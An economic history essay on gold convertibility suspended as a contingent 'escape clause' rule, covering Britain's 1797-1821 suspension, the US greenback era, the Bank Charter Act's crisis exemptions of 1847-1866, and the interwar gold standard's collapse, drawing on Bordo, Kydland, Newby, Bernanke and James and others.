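Britain had been on gold in practice since 1717. In February 1797 it was at war with France and feared an invasion. A run on banks outside London had depleted the Bank of England's gold reserve. On February 26 the government allowed the Bank to stop redeeming its notes in gold. The same order recommended resumption by June 24, and people expected the suspension to last a few months.

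The Bank of England's suspension of gold payments, which began in 1797, lasted 24 years. The Bank, then a private company that also served as the government's banker, lent freely against government securities to pay for the war. The pound fell on the foreign exchange market, and the Bank repeatedly asked to extend the suspension. In 1810 a parliamentary committee published the Bullion Report, which blamed the fall on the Bank's note issue. The committee wanted the Bank to resume payments at the old parity in two years, even if the war continued.

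The government refused to resume gold payments in wartime, but it did not argue that the war made the suspension necessary. According to Bordo and Kydland, it feared that this argument would weaken confidence in the paper pound at home and abroad. Instead, it disputed that the pound had depreciated and listed possible causes unrelated to the money supply. Over the next ten years, there was little discussion of abandoning gold permanently or returning to it at a lower parity.

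The war ended in 1815, which removed the reason for the suspension. Parliament and the government tried to set a date for resumption, first in 1816 and then in 1818. Each time the Bank asked for a postponement, citing an unfavorable exchange rate. It may also have feared losing its gold as investors moved capital back to the continent.

Parliament set a timetable in July 1819 with Peel's Act. From February 1, 1820, the Bank would redeem notes in gold bars, at a price per ounce that started above the old parity and came down in stages. From May 1, 1823, anyone could demand gold coin at the old price. To make this possible, the government agreed to pay off securities that the Bank held, and the Bank agreed to reduce its note issue. Farmers and Birmingham manufacturers, whom falling prices had hurt, campaigned for a lower parity. They failed, and the Bank resumed full payments in 1821, two years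 ahead of the deadline. By then prices were back to where they had been before the suspension.

### The United States, 1862 to 1879

The US government at first planned to pay for the Civil War with loans and taxes, but within a year it was also printing paper notes called greenbacks. Congress authorized them in the Legal Tender Acts and presumed they would become convertible into gold, but it set no date or terms. The dollar's prewar parity, in place since 1837, was $20.67 per ounce of gold.

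In April 1866, a year after the war, Congress passed the Contraction Act, which provided for a limited withdrawal of greenbacks as a step toward the old parity. Prices fell, the public protested, and Congress repealed the act in February 1868. For the next seven years, supporters of a quick return fought a loose alliance of opponents. Some wanted to abandon gold, and others wanted a lower parity. A third group mainly wanted to avoid a painful fall in prices and proposed keeping the number of notes steady until the economy had grown enough to support the old parity. This third position was compatible with a contingent rule if the rule allowed a long adjustment period.

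Policy changed direction several times. In March 1869 Congress guaranteed that the government would repay the principal of its bonds in gold. The Supreme Court declared the Legal Tender Acts unconstitutional in February 1870 and reversed itself in May 1871. In 1873 the government reissued $26 million of retired greenbacks. In 1875 a Republican Congress near the end of its term passed the Resumption Act, which set January 1, 1879, as the date for the return to gold.

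The presidential election of 1876 put that date in doubt. Rutherford Hayes, who supported the return to gold, beat Samuel Tilden, a Democrat more sympathetic to paper money, by one electoral vote. The historian Irwin Unger, whom Bordo and Kydland cite, thought that Tilden might have changed the date but would not have prevented the return. Under Hayes, the Treasury resumed payments on schedule at the prewar parity.

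### Did people expect the return?

A promise to return to gold can help a government in wartime only if people believe it at the time. For Britain, the evidence on whether they did comes from how the government paid for the war. Between 1793 and 1815, taxes covered 58 percent of wartime spending, bonds 40.5 percent and newly created base money (coin, notes and bank reserves) only 1.5 percent. In the American Civil War, the figures were 21, 61 and 18 percent. The money shares are minimum estimates, at least for Britain, because commercial banks also created money to help finance the war.

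A government free to print money indefinitely would coordinate taxes and money creation to spread the burden of war finance over time. According to Bordo and Kydland, the British government did this with taxes but not with money creation, and they infer that its promise to return to gold restrained it. Their inference treats the Bank of England as an arm of the government. They defend this because the government was the Bank's customer and the Bank needed it to renew its charter, but some historians disagree. If the Bank was more independent than they assume, its own caution might explain part of the restraint.

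France followed stricter financial policies than Britain, but Bordo and White (1990) argue in *British and French Finance During the Napoleonic Wars* that Napoleon's government relied on taxes because it had little choice. Earlier French governments had ruined the country's reputation with lenders, so borrowing would have been extremely expensive. The government also couldn't resort to printing money again, because the revolutionary government had printed the assignat, a paper currency, until it collapsed in hyperinflation. Bordo and White (1991) conclude in *A Tale of Two Currencies* that Britain could leave gold and borrow heavily because its credibility was strong. Orthodox finance was therefore a misleading sign of which country lenders trusted.

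Britain reassured lenders by introducing its first income tax as well as by promising to return to gold. Antipa and Chamley (2017), in *Monetary and Fiscal Policy in England during the French Wars (1793-1821)*, argue that innovations such as the suspension and the new tax signaled that the government would do what was necessary to win without endangering its finances. It is therefore hard to tell how much of lenders' confidence came from the gold promise and how much from the government's ability to tax.

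For the United States, bond prices give a more direct measure. The government had issued some bonds that paid in greenbacks and others that paid in gold. Investors accepted a lower interest rate on the greenback bonds, which makes sense only if they expected greenbacks to gain value against gold. The economist Charles Calomiris used the gap between the two rates to estimate how fast investors expected greenbacks to rise, then subtracted how fast they actually rose. Bordo and Kydland report his results for each half-year from 1869 to 1878.

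The forecast errors are close to zero in most periods. If investors had thought there was a substantial chance that the government would never return to gold, they would have kept expecting too small a rise, and the errors would have been consistently negative. The two exceptions are the first halves of 1869 and 1876. In 1869 the error was 1.53, presumably in percentage points a year, so investors expected a faster rise than they got. Bordo and Kydland link this to the new guarantee to repay bonds in gold. In 1876 the error was −1.46, which they attribute to fear that the election would prevent the return to gold.

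This is good evidence that investors expected a return to gold, but it starts four years after the war ended. It leaves out the years when Congress issued the greenbacks and those when Congress passed and then repealed the Contraction Act. Most of the evidence concerns a promise that Congress had already reinforced, rather than an understanding that people shared when the suspension began.

Bordo and Kydland also tested whether high inflation in one year tended to persist into the next, as it might if people no longer believed their country would return to gold. They found little persistence in Britain, the United States, France or Italy, even during suspensions. But they acknowledge that their tests have little power to detect persistence, and the greenback period was the only episode in which a test for lasting changes in inflation detected one.

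The evidence is mixed on whether the gold standard attracted London lending to the United States. Bordo and Schwartz measured how much investors paid in London for new American securities between 1865 and 1914. The amount rose significantly in 1870 and 1871, after the gold guarantee, and the largest increase of the period came in the two years after the Resumption Act. But after the United States returned to gold, the amount was well below its average during the suspension. Lenders may have responded to news about the return, but being on gold was clearly not the main thing that attracted them. Bordo and Schwartz did not control for interest rates or economic growth, and they treat any connection as only suggestive.

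### Why a government would return

Returning to gold was painful in both countries, and by the end of the war the government had already spent the money it had borrowed. A time-inconsistent plan should fail in this situation. Bordo and Kydland explain the return by arguing that people accepted paper money only because it represented gold, so everyone saw a suspension as temporary. Newby (2009), in *The Suspension of the Gold Standard as Sustainable Monetary Policy*, objects that this makes the return look automatic. Governments often gave no date or changed the one they had given, and they faced strong political opposition. She therefore models the return as something a government might choose not to do.

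In her model, workers and firms set wages in advance, as in the models of Barro and Gordon and of Obstfeld. War breaks out unexpectedly, and people rush to exchange their notes for gold. The central bank suspends convertibility, a default that everyone excuses. It then prints notes, which pays for some of the government's spending and raises output because prices rise faster than wages. When peace comes, it has to withdraw the extra notes. Prices fall below what workers and firms expected when they set wages, so output falls. The central bank could avoid this by printing more notes, but nobody would excuse that second default.

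The public's threat to stop using paper money deters the central bank. If it breaks its promise, people accept only gold coins from then on. Coins wear out, cost gold to mint, and leave the bank with no notes to lend to firms and the government. The central bank returns to gold if

V ≥ Uᵃ + [β/(1 − β)] × Uˢ

Here V is the value to society of going through the adjustment and then staying on gold. Uᵃ is society's welfare in the period when the bank breaks its promise, Uˢ is society's welfare in each later period with coins alone, and β is the discount factor. Newby sets β at 0.99, so the permanent loss from a coin-only economy counts 99 times as much as the same loss in one period.

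The condition also limits how much money the central bank can print during the war. The more notes it issues, the more it has to withdraw later, which makes default more attractive. In Newby's example, with one period of war and one of adjustment, the bank can multiply the supply of paper money by up to 2.30 and still prefer returning to gold over defaulting. This figure is an illustration rather than an estimate for any real war, and it depends partly on her assumption that a default means a fourfold increase in the rate of money growth.

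In Barro and Gordon's model, the public distrusts a government for only one period after it cheats, which is too short to sustain zero inflation. Newby gets a stronger result largely because the punishment in her model never ends. France's experience with the assignats comes close to that punishment. In 1796, after hyperinflation, the French government declared that all 44 billion of them were no longer money, and Bordo and White find that the memory still constrained Napoleon. But people elsewhere kept using inconvertible paper for decades after their government had left gold. If the real punishment is milder than Newby assumes, a government has less reason to return to gold, and it can print less during a war before people stop believing its promise to return.

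### Countries that did not return

Britain and the United States returned to gold at the old parity, but many other countries did not. Newby, drawing on surveys by Bordo and his co-authors, counts 38 suspensions in 21 countries before the Second World War. The government returned to gold without devaluing in 24 of them.

Bordo and Schwartz divide the 21 countries into a core of four (Britain, France, Germany and the United States) and 17 peripheral countries. France suspended convertibility after the revolution of 1848 and again in 1870 during its war with Prussia, and returned at the old parity both times. In the decades before most of Europe suspended again in 1914, several peripheral countries were just as reliable, including Australia, Canada, the Scandinavian countries, Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland.

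Italy behaved very differently. It suspended convertibility in 1866 to pay for a war against Austria, which fits the rule, but then ran large budget deficits and did not return to gold until the 1880s. By 1894 it had left again, without a major war, and it kept an inconvertible paper currency until 1927, when it returned at a lower parity. Its currency was convertible for only 14 of the 52 years before the First World War.

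After adjusting for changes in the exchange rate, Bordo and Kydland find that Italian government bonds paid over 2 percent a year more than French ones during Italy's first suspension of convertibility. The gap averaged close to zero while Italy was on gold. It was about 2 percent again early in the second suspension but fell to 0.5 percent after 1902, while Italy was still on paper money. By then the government was often running budget surpluses and the money supply was growing slowly. Bordo and Kydland see this as a sign that Italy's authorities still felt bound by the gold rule. The narrower gap also suggests that a government could regain most of its standing with lenders through careful budgets, without restoring convertibility.

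Chile shows how hard it could be to restore convertibility once a government had lost control of its note issue. It made bank notes inconvertible in 1878 after bad harvests and a run on its banks. An 1887 law required the government to retire and burn some of its own notes, but the number in circulation rose. The government applied a second law, passed in 1892, more strictly, and the currency gained value until political discontent led the government to issue more notes. Chile restored convertibility in 1895 at a lower parity. Three years later, rumors of war with Argentina caused another run on the banks, and the legislature ended convertibility again.

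According to Bordo and Schwartz, the countries that kept the rule were richer and more industrial, with stable politics and leaders who valued stable money. Countries that relied on exports of a few raw materials could lose much of their income when world prices fell. These differences make it hard to tell whether keeping the rule produced stability or stability made the rule easier to keep.

They estimated the size of the shocks to each economy, assuming that supply shocks, such as a bad harvest, change output permanently, while demand shocks, which often come from government policy, change it only temporarily. In the core countries, supply shocks were more than twice as large before 1914 as after the Second World War, so the rule did not survive there merely because times were calm. Peripheral countries generally faced larger shocks of both kinds, which may partly excuse their record. But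 the researchers warn that the method can confuse the two kinds, since a change in demand may also have permanent effects.

### Is the rule visible only in hindsight?

A historian can describe a suspension as part of a rule if the government later returned to gold at the old parity, and as a breach of the rule if it did not. If the later outcome is the only way to tell the two apart, the idea of a contingent rule explains nothing. Bordo and Kydland recognize this difficulty and suggest looking at evidence from the time, such as official statements, parliamentary debates, how often a country suspended, and whether people's decisions showed that their expectations had changed.

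The British evidence fits the escape-clause account fairly well on the price at which gold payments would resume. The government announced in 1797 that the suspension would be short, and even its critics in 1810 took the old parity for granted. The timing fits badly. Bordo and Kydland themselves describe the Bank's repeated requests for postponement, especially after 1815, as discretionary policy, and add that each delay made people doubt that the government would ever resume payments. They also find elements of discretion in the American policy reversals after the Civil War. Bordo and Schwartz are more lenient and treat the whole British suspension, including the years after 1815, as a proper use of the escape clause.

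Both papers allow a government a period of adjustment after a war, but neither says how long it should be. Britain returned to gold six years after its war ended in 1815, or about three years after if the war is counted as lasting until Allied troops left France in 1818, which Bordo and Kydland say one could argue. The United States took almost fourteen years after the Civil War. Nobody who bought a bond in 1797 or 1862 could have known how long the return to gold would take, and the timing mattered to investors. Someone who bought a greenback for 80 cents' worth of gold would gain 5.7 percent a year if the return took four years, but only 1.6 percent if it took fourteen.

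The evidence therefore supports a looser rule than the formal one. People could rely on a return to the old parity but had to guess when it would happen. Even the parity was less secure in the United States than in Britain. Bordo and Kydland suggest that this was partly because far more Americans could vote. Falling prices made debts harder to repay, and many of the people hurt by this in Britain could not vote. In the United States they could, and opponents of the return to gold came close to winning.

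## The British note-issue limit and its three crisis exemptions, 1847 to 1866

After Britain returned to gold in 1821, anyone with a Bank of England note could again exchange it for gold at the old price. The Bank still decided how many notes to issue, and many people blamed the crises of 1825 and 1837 on its issuing too many. In 1844 Parliament passed the Bank Charter Act, which limited the note issue so that the Bank would always have enough gold to redeem its notes. The limit was a secondary rule that protected the main one, convertibility. In the panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866, the government told the Bank that it could exceed the limit, and the Bank kept paying gold. In 1797, by contrast, the Bank had stopped paying gold so that it could keep lending.

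### A fixed limit on notes

The Act divided the Bank into two departments. The Issue Department could issue £14 million of notes against government debt and other securities, but it had to back every further note with gold or a limited amount of silver. The £14 million could rise only when another English bank gave up its right to issue notes. The first return under the Act, from September 1844, showed £28.4 million of notes, about half of them backed by metal (Withers and Palgrave 1910, *The English Banking System*). Beyond the £14 million, the department worked much like a currency board. Argentina's dollar peg later put a similar limit on emergency lending.

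The Banking Department took deposits and made loans like any other bank. It could pay out only the notes and coin it already held. Other banks kept their spare cash with it, so its reserve was the whole country's emergency supply of cash.

The Act had no procedure for emergencies, although the Bank's governor and deputy governor had suggested to Robert Peel, the prime minister, that three ministers might authorize the Bank to issue notes above the limit in such cases, according to extracts from John Clapham's history of the Bank on The Peel Web. John Masterman, a member of Parliament for the City of London, feared that the rigid limit might cause panic when times were hard. The Earl of Radnor objected that the limit would prevent the generous lending with which the Bank had restored confidence in 1825.

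### Automatic rule or judgment

The Act's supporters belonged to the Currency School, whose leading figure was the banker Samuel Jones Loyd. They held that a currency of notes and coin should grow and shrink exactly as a currency of gold alone would. The Dutch central banker N. G. Pierson, whose account Withers and Palgrave reprint, explains why with the example of a country that needs 100 units of money, uses only gold, and exports 10. The remaining 90 are too few, so prices fall, exports rise and the gold comes back. If the country instead uses 50 units of gold and 50 of notes, its banks can replace the lost 10 with new notes. Prices then don't fall and the gold does not return, so the banks can keep issuing notes in this way until they have no gold left to redeem them.

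Loyd did not trust the Bank's directors to prevent this. He argued that people who hold deposits and lend to merchants are strongly tempted to issue more notes when trade is under pressure. In 1848 he told a House of Commons committee that the Bank had repeatedly failed to take the necessary steps, and that protecting convertibility "could not be safely intrusted to any discretionary action".

The Banking School, whose best-known member was the economist Thomas Tooke, replied that notes needed no regulation beyond convertibility, because people would return any they did not want. Critics also objected that the Act prescribed the same response whatever the reason for a loss of gold, when the Bank needed to use judgment. Horsley Palmer, a former governor, told the House of Lords that the Bank should raise its interest rate when gold was going abroad, but could safely lend more when frightened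 people at home were withdrawing money.

Pierson found a serious mistake in each school's argument. The Banking School was right that surplus notes come back, but people exchange them for gold. In his example, a bank with £18 million of notes outstanding and £8 million of gold lends another £2 million of notes that nobody needs. It ends up with the same £18 million outstanding but only £6 million of gold. The Currency School had overlooked bank deposits, which people could spend by check much as they spent notes and which the Act left unregulated. Pierson thought the Banking School's mistake was more dangerous.

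### How the limit fed a panic

Peel's supporters expected an outflow of gold to reduce the notes in circulation automatically. But as Huang and Thomas explain in *The ghost of crises past, present and future*, the Banking Department could cancel this effect by lending notes from its reserve. In the two years after the Act, it cut its lending rate from 4 to 2.5 percent to compete for business. Early in 1847, bad harvests led Britain to import more grain and pay for it in gold, yet the Bank was still lending below market rates. By April its reserve was dangerously low, and it had to cut lending suddenly.

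In a panic, merchants and bankers wanted Bank of England notes because they were the safest asset. Banks called in their loans to discount houses, firms that bought merchants' bills before they fell due, and the discount houses borrowed from the Bank of England to repay them. Each new demand for notes reduced the Banking Department's reserve, and the Issue Department could not refill it without more gold, however good the borrowers' security. The Bank published its accounts, so people could see the reserve shrinking. They expected the Bank to run out of notes to lend soon, so they borrowed before they needed to and held on to the notes they had, which made the reserve fall faster.

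On the night of November 12, 1857, the Banking Department had only £131,000 in notes and £450,000 in coin. The Issue Department, in the same building, had £6.5 million in gold, which the Act reserved for people who already held notes.

Samuel Gurney, a leading bill broker, told the Lords that in the autumn of 1847 people began to fear they would not be able to get notes at all. He thought that without this fear, the notes the public already had would have been more than enough. He traced the first business failures to the grain trade, but blamed the Act for how bad the panic became. His account describes multiple equilibria, much as in Obstfeld's model of devaluation, because the same stock of notes could be ample or far too small depending on whether people expected to be able to borrow more.

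### Three letters to the Bank

In each crisis, the prime minister and the Chancellor of the Exchequer wrote to the Bank. The Act gave them no power to suspend the limit, so they promised that if the Bank exceeded it, they would ask Parliament for a bill of indemnity to excuse the breach.

| | 1847 | 1857 | 1866 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of letter | October 25 | November 12 | May 11 |
| Signed by | Russell and Wood | Palmerston and Lewis | Russell and Gladstone |
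| Minimum interest rate | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Largest excess in public hands | None | £928,000 | None |
| Time at that rate | 27 days | Cut to 4% in stages over about three months | 95 days |

In 1847 a good harvest brought down the price of grain, which ruined merchants who had bet on high prices and then hurt their lenders. The panic that followed ended almost as soon as the letter appeared, and the Bank never needed to exceed the limit. George Carr Glyn, a London banker, told the Lords that the panic had arisen because people knew the Bank could not go beyond £14 million even if it wished to.

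The 1857 panic followed the failure of several banks and of firms that traded with America. Gold had stopped flowing abroad, but over £2 million of it went to Scotland and Ireland in four weeks. On November 13, the day after the letter, the Bank used its permission to create £2 million of additional notes, most of which it kept in reserve. According to its daily accounts, notes in public hands exceeded the limit by £186,000 that night. The excess peaked at £928,000 on November 20 and fell to £81,000 on November 25. It rose again briefly but was gone by December 1, although the Bank still had the additional £2 million on its books.

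Relief came more slowly than in 1847. The Bank's lending kept growing until November 21, nine days after the letter. But the new notes did not drain the gold backing the old ones. The Issue Department's gold fell to £6.1 million on November 18 and had recovered to £6.9 million by December 1, more than it held when the letter arrived.

The 1866 panic began on May 10, when the discount house Overend, Gurney & Company closed with £18.7 million of liabilities. The Bank had refused to rescue the firm because it was insolvent. On May 11 the Bank lent more than £4 million to other firms, and its governors expected their reserve to fall from £5.7 million to about £3 million. They told William Gladstone, the Chancellor, that they saw no reason to think this would be too little unless people hoarded the money they had withdrawn. London's bankers disagreed and pressed him to act. He announced the exemption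 that night, and the panic subsided almost immediately, according to *The politics of last resort lending and the Overend & Gurney crisis* (Schneider, 2021).

The Bank again stayed within the limit, but this time with outside help. Schneider found that from May 15 to June 6 the London and Westminster Bank lent it between £80,000 and £200,000 of notes each evening and took them back in the morning. The statistician William Newmarch, who managed accounts at a private bank, said other banks did the same. On May 31 the Bank reported a reserve of only £415,410 in notes. Schneider concludes that without these loans it would have had to use the exemption, so the Bank's formal compliance in 1866 is weaker evidence of restraint than its compliance in 1847.

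### A price on the exemption

If bankers can count on an exemption, they have less reason to keep enough cash of their own. The ministers' main safeguard was a high interest rate, which the 1847 letter justified as a way to keep the additional lending "within reasonable limits". A three-month loan at 10 percent a year costs 2.5 percent of the sum borrowed, compared with 1 percent at a rate of 4 percent. A sound merchant facing ruin would gladly pay the difference, but someone borrowing only as a precaution might decide against it. A high rate also attracts money from abroad, which helps protect the gold reserve while the Bank is lending more.

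Walter Bagehot, who edited *The Economist* during the 1866 crisis, developed this practice into a general rule in *Lombard Street* (1873). In a panic, the Bank should lend quickly and freely to solvent firms that are short of cash. It should charge more than the market rate and accept any security that would be good in ordinary times. Bagehot wanted the Bank to commit to this in advance, so that people would have less reason to panic.

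Thomson Hankey, a former governor of the Bank, thought this doctrine "most mischievous". He argued that bankers would take more risks and keep smaller reserves if they knew they could always borrow. Charging a high rate only partly meets this objection, because bankers pay it only if a crisis comes but profit from the risks every year until then.

The Bank never made the commitment Bagehot wanted. In September 1866 its governor, Henry Holland, told shareholders that nobody with proper security had failed to obtain relief. Bagehot took this as an admission that the Bank had a duty to support other banks. Schneider thinks Holland was deliberately ambiguous so that the Bank could refuse to lend next time. The Bank's refusal to save Overend, its largest commercial rival, made that threat believable.

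The ministers' letters also tried to limit the Bank's gain by reserving the profits on excess notes for the public, which came close to the penalty that Flood and Isard later proposed. Schneider argues that this gave the Bank a reason to avoid using the exemption in 1866, when its profits for the half-year to August were 38 percent higher than a year earlier. But if the Bank had exceeded the limit, it would at worst have lost the extra profit from doing so. Huang and Thomas also find no evidence that the Bank ever handed any such profits to the government, even though it exceeded the limit in 1857.

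A penalty rate can also last too long. *The Economist* complained in July 1866 that ten weeks at 10 percent had made foreign creditors "incurably distrustful" of English merchants. Other critics said the rate was bringing down sound firms.

### Did the limit become a fiction?

The government granted three exemptions in less than twenty years, and bankers came to expect them. A decade after the 1866 crisis, the general manager of Parr's Bank complained that the Bank of England's governors let themselves drift toward suspension of the limit because they knew the government would step in at the last moment. On this view, the limit no longer restrained the Bank of England in a crisis and only prolonged the fear while everyone waited for the government's letter granting an exemption. Palgrave, who lived through 1866, thought that doubt about whether the letter would come had added greatly to the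 anxiety. After the 1847 crisis, a House of Lords committee had recommended giving the Bank wider discretion, but Parliament left the limit in place. In 1910 the Bank could still exceed it only with an exemption of the same kind.

Between panics, however, the limit restrained the Bank. In May 1866 *The Economist* severely criticized the Act for turning panic into frenzy, but credited it with making the directors raise interest rates early when gold was going abroad. Before 1844 they had often waited too long. The limit was exceeded only once, for less than three weeks, and the excess peaked at about 4 percent of the notes in public hands.

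Huang and Thomas suggest that in 1878 and 1890 people expected the government to lift the limit if necessary, and that this probably kept them from rushing for notes. This suggests that the limit was no longer absolute, but also that expecting an exemption could prevent the panic that would have made one necessary. The limit seems to have survived as a rule for ordinary times, though the high interest rate was probably not the only reason. The letters also did not change the gold price, so people who had hoarded notes gained nothing when the government lifted the limit, unlike people who sold an EMS currency before a devaluation.

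People who confused the limit with convertibility were harder to reassure. In 1866 many foreigners thought that Britain had stopped paying gold. The Foreign Office sent a circular to correct them, which only increased their distrust, according to a later history that Withers and Palgrave quote. The remedy also depended on people at home wanting notes rather than gold. Palmer thought the Bank could safely lend more in a domestic panic, except one in which people lost faith in paper money itself, "against which nothing can protect the Bank".

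## The return to gold and its collapse between the world wars

When the First World War broke out in 1914, Britain and most other countries on gold suspended convertibility. Britain returned in April 1925 at its prewar parity, which made a pound worth about 4.87 dollars. The return came almost six and a half years after the fighting ended, about as long as it had taken after 1815, so Britain had kept to the contingent rule reasonably well. It left gold again in September 1931, this time in peacetime, and did not go back.

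### The case for the old parity and the case against

Britain had earned a reputation for keeping the rule by returning to gold in 1821. Bordo and Schwartz suggest that such a reputation may have made it easier for governments to borrow in later wars. Bernanke and James (1991), in *The Gold Standard, Deflation, and Financial Crisis in the Great Depression*, consider this a possible motive for the general return to gold. They are more confident that countries returned because people were tired of monetary disorder, after hyperinflation in Central Europe and milder but still serious inflation in many other countries.

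The economist John Maynard Keynes objected that the old parity would overvalue the pound. If British goods cost 10 percent too much abroad at that rate, for example, British prices and wages would have to fall by about a tenth before exporters could compete. Workers resist wage cuts, so the Bank of England would have to keep credit tight until unemployment forced wages down. Borrowers would still owe the same number of pounds and would have to repay them out of lower incomes.

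Other countries' experience gave his objection some support. Sweden's return to its prewar parity in 1922 came with deflation and a severe fall in output, while Finland accepted that its currency had lost value and avoided both, according to research that Eichengreen and Simmons (1993) summarize in *International Economics and Domestic Politics*. France returned to gold between 1926 and 1928 at a new parity that many people thought undervalued the franc. By the end of 1928, almost every major economy except Spain and Japan was back on gold.

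### Why the new system pushed prices down

A country that lost gold had to reduce its money supply and accept deflation, or eventually run out of reserves. A country that gained gold was supposed to expand its money supply and let prices rise, but nothing forced it to. Bernanke and James agree with the economist Peter Temin that this asymmetry was the system's most important flaw.

Reserve laws made the flaw worse. Britain still had a fixed limit on notes without gold backing, so losing £1 million in gold required it to cut notes by £1 million. Most countries instead required the central bank to hold gold worth a fixed share of its liabilities, usually close to 40 percent. At that ratio, losing 1 million in gold could force the bank to cut its liabilities by 2.5 million. The laws also tied up most of the gold that was meant to protect the currency. In 1929, 41 countries held $9.4 billion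 of gold, but only $2.2 billion was above the legal minimum.

A conference at Genoa in 1922 recommended that central banks economize on gold by also holding convertible foreign currencies, mainly pounds and dollars. These reserves became risky as soon as anyone expected a devaluation, and in the early 1930s central banks sold them en masse.

The first push toward deflation came from France and the United States, which together held close to 60 percent of the world's monetary gold. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tightened credit in 1928, largely to curb stock market speculation. France's share of the gold held by 24 countries rose from about 15 percent in 1928 to 32 percent in 1932, yet French prices did not rise. One reason was that the law barred the Bank of France from putting more money into circulation by buying government securities on the open market. Many European countries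 had imposed such restrictions during the 1920s to prevent another inflation, but France's made it harder to stop a deflation.

Once prices were falling, a central bank that acted alone to raise them lost gold and had to reverse course. Wholesale prices in the countries on gold fell by about 13 percent in 1930 and about the same in 1931. Someone who borrowed at the end of 1929 therefore owed close to 30 percent more two years later, measured in goods and before interest.

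### From falling prices to failing banks

Falling prices reduce what a bank's borrowers earn but not what the bank owes its depositors, because deposits are fixed sums. At first the borrowers bear the loss, but when their capital is gone, the bank is left with collateral worth less than the loan. Depositors who suspect this withdraw their money, and the bank has to call in loans from firms that might otherwise have survived.

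In Britain's panics of 1847 to 1866, the Bank of England could meet most of the demand with notes. But in 1931, many depositors in central Europe were foreigners who wanted to take their money out of the country, so a run on the banks also drained the reserves. Bernanke and James find that central banks typically responded to panics by tightening credit, because they had to protect convertibility.

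The worst phase began in May 1931, when Austria's Creditanstalt failed. The bank owned 64 companies that accounted for 65 percent of the country's nominal capital. The authorities had pushed it into a merger with another failing bank in 1929, and its insolvency came to light when a director refused to sign an optimistic financial statement. By July there were runs in Germany, Hungary, Poland and Latvia. In the United States, 1,860 banks failed between August 1931 and January 1932.

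Bernanke and James compared 11 countries that had serious banking crises with 13 that did not. In 1930 the two groups had similar deflation, and industrial production fell by 8 percent in the first group and 6 percent in the second. In 1932 it fell by 16 percent in the countries with crises and by 2 percent in the others. They estimate that a full year of panic reduced the growth of industrial production by more than 16 percentage points, after allowing for prices, exports, wages and interest rates. They had to judge which crises were serious, but leaving out France and Italy, the two most debatable cases, made little difference.

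Gold alone did not cause these panics. The Netherlands stayed on gold until 1936 without a widespread run, possibly because it had restructured its weak banks in the 1920s. Almost no country had a serious panic after leaving gold, but by then most had also reformed their banks.

### Britain leaves first and France last

Britain suspended convertibility in September 1931, when it was losing gold and London's merchant banks were rumored to face heavy losses in central Europe. Denmark, Norway and Sweden suspended the same month, Finland in October and Japan in December. The United States suspended in March 1933 during a nationwide banking panic and devalued in April.

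The countries that stayed on gold became known as the gold bloc. In May 1934 Italy imposed exchange controls, which restrict the purchase of foreign currency. Belgium devalued in March 1935 because defending the parity was draining its banks. France and the Netherlands devalued in October 1936.

*The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression* (Eichengreen and Irwin, 2009) finds that countries that stayed on gold resorted to tariffs, import quotas and exchange controls more than those that had left. Countries on gold could not make imports more expensive by letting their currencies fall, so they restricted imports directly.

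### Countries that left earlier recovered earlier

The evidence that leaving gold helped begins with Eichengreen and Sachs (1984), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*. They compared ten European economies in 1929 and 1935, using the gold value of each currency and an index of industrial production, both set at 100 in 1929. The line that best fits their data is

production in 1935 = 153.9 − 0.69 × currency value in 1935

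The formula implies production of about 85 for France, where the franc was still at 100, and about 113 for Britain, where the pound had fallen to 59. It explains a little over half of the variation in production among the ten countries. Those that devalued further also tended to have lower real wages, higher exports and, except where controls were strict, lower central bank interest rates.

Bernanke and James extended the comparison to 24 countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, with annual data from 1930 to 1936. They counted a country as having left gold once it suspended payments, devalued or imposed exchange controls. The table shows the approximate average growth rates they found for industrial production, in percent.

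| | 1932 | 1933 | 1934 | 1935 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries on gold | −18 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Countries off gold | −6 | 8 | 12 | 9 |

Over the four years, growth was about seven percentage points a year higher in countries off gold, although the two groups did equally well in 1933. In 1932, prices fell by about 13 percent in countries on gold and by only 1 percent elsewhere. Wolf (2010) writes in *Europe's Great Depression* that recovery generally began about half a year after a country left gold.

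### What the comparisons cannot settle

Governments chose when to leave gold, so the countries that left early may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their recovery. Eichengreen and Sachs offer three replies. First, devaluation came before recovery in every case, at least in annual data. Second, fast-growing countries were gaining gold, so growth is unlikely to have forced them to devalue. Third, when a country left depended heavily on its experience in the 1920s. Britain had fought to restore its old parity and gave it up with little hesitation, while the currency crises of 1922 to 1926 had turned French opinion so strongly against devaluation that nobody in power would consider it before 1936.

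The third reply is weaker than it looks, because Bernanke and James find that economic trouble in the 1920s also left countries more vulnerable to bank panics. A country's history could therefore have affected its recovery in ways other than through the date it left gold. Their production figures better support a causal effect of leaving gold, since the two groups of countries diverged only after one had left. Production fell by 5 percent in 1930 and 12 percent in 1931 in the countries that left in 1931, compared with 4 and 11 percent in the three countries still on gold in 1936.

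Even if leaving gold did cause faster growth, the gap between the groups overstates what the world gained. A devaluation takes customers from neighboring countries by making their goods relatively expensive. It can also help those neighbors if the devaluing country creates enough money to lower interest rates abroad, but in Eichengreen and Sachs's model, the devaluing country must lose gold for this to happen. The countries that devalued mostly gained gold, so Eichengreen and Sachs conclude that their neighbors were worse off. Some of the seven-point gap may therefore be harm to the countries that stayed on gold.

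In the same model, a joint devaluation gives no country an advantage over the others, but it raises the value of every country's gold. If central banks issue more money against that gold, interest rates fall and output rises everywhere. If they don't, the devaluation changes only the bookkeeping. Governments in the 1930s mostly left one at a time, and each departure led speculators to look for the next country to leave. The departures also made exchange rates more variable and harder to predict, as Eichengreen notes in *Relaxing the External Constraint*.

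It is also unclear which part of leaving gold helped countries recover. Eichengreen and Sachs emphasize lower real wages, but Bernanke and James find no statistically significant effect of wages once they include the other channels. In 1932 the money supply grew only slightly faster in countries off gold than in those on it, though the difference in prices was already large. Bernanke and James also count countries such as Germany, which kept its official parity behind exchange controls, as having left gold, and so group them with Britain. Mitchener and Wandschneider (2014), in *Capital Controls and Recovery from the Financial Crisis of the 1930s*, find that exchange controls did not speed up recovery compared with leaving gold and floating. Governments that kept their official parity but restricted payments seem to have benefited less than those that floated.

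### Why people stopped expecting a return

Under the nineteenth-century rule, when a country suspended gold convertibility, people still bought its currency because they expected a return to the old parity. Eichengreen and Sachs report that there was "nearly no mention" of a return after Britain suspended convertibility in 1931.

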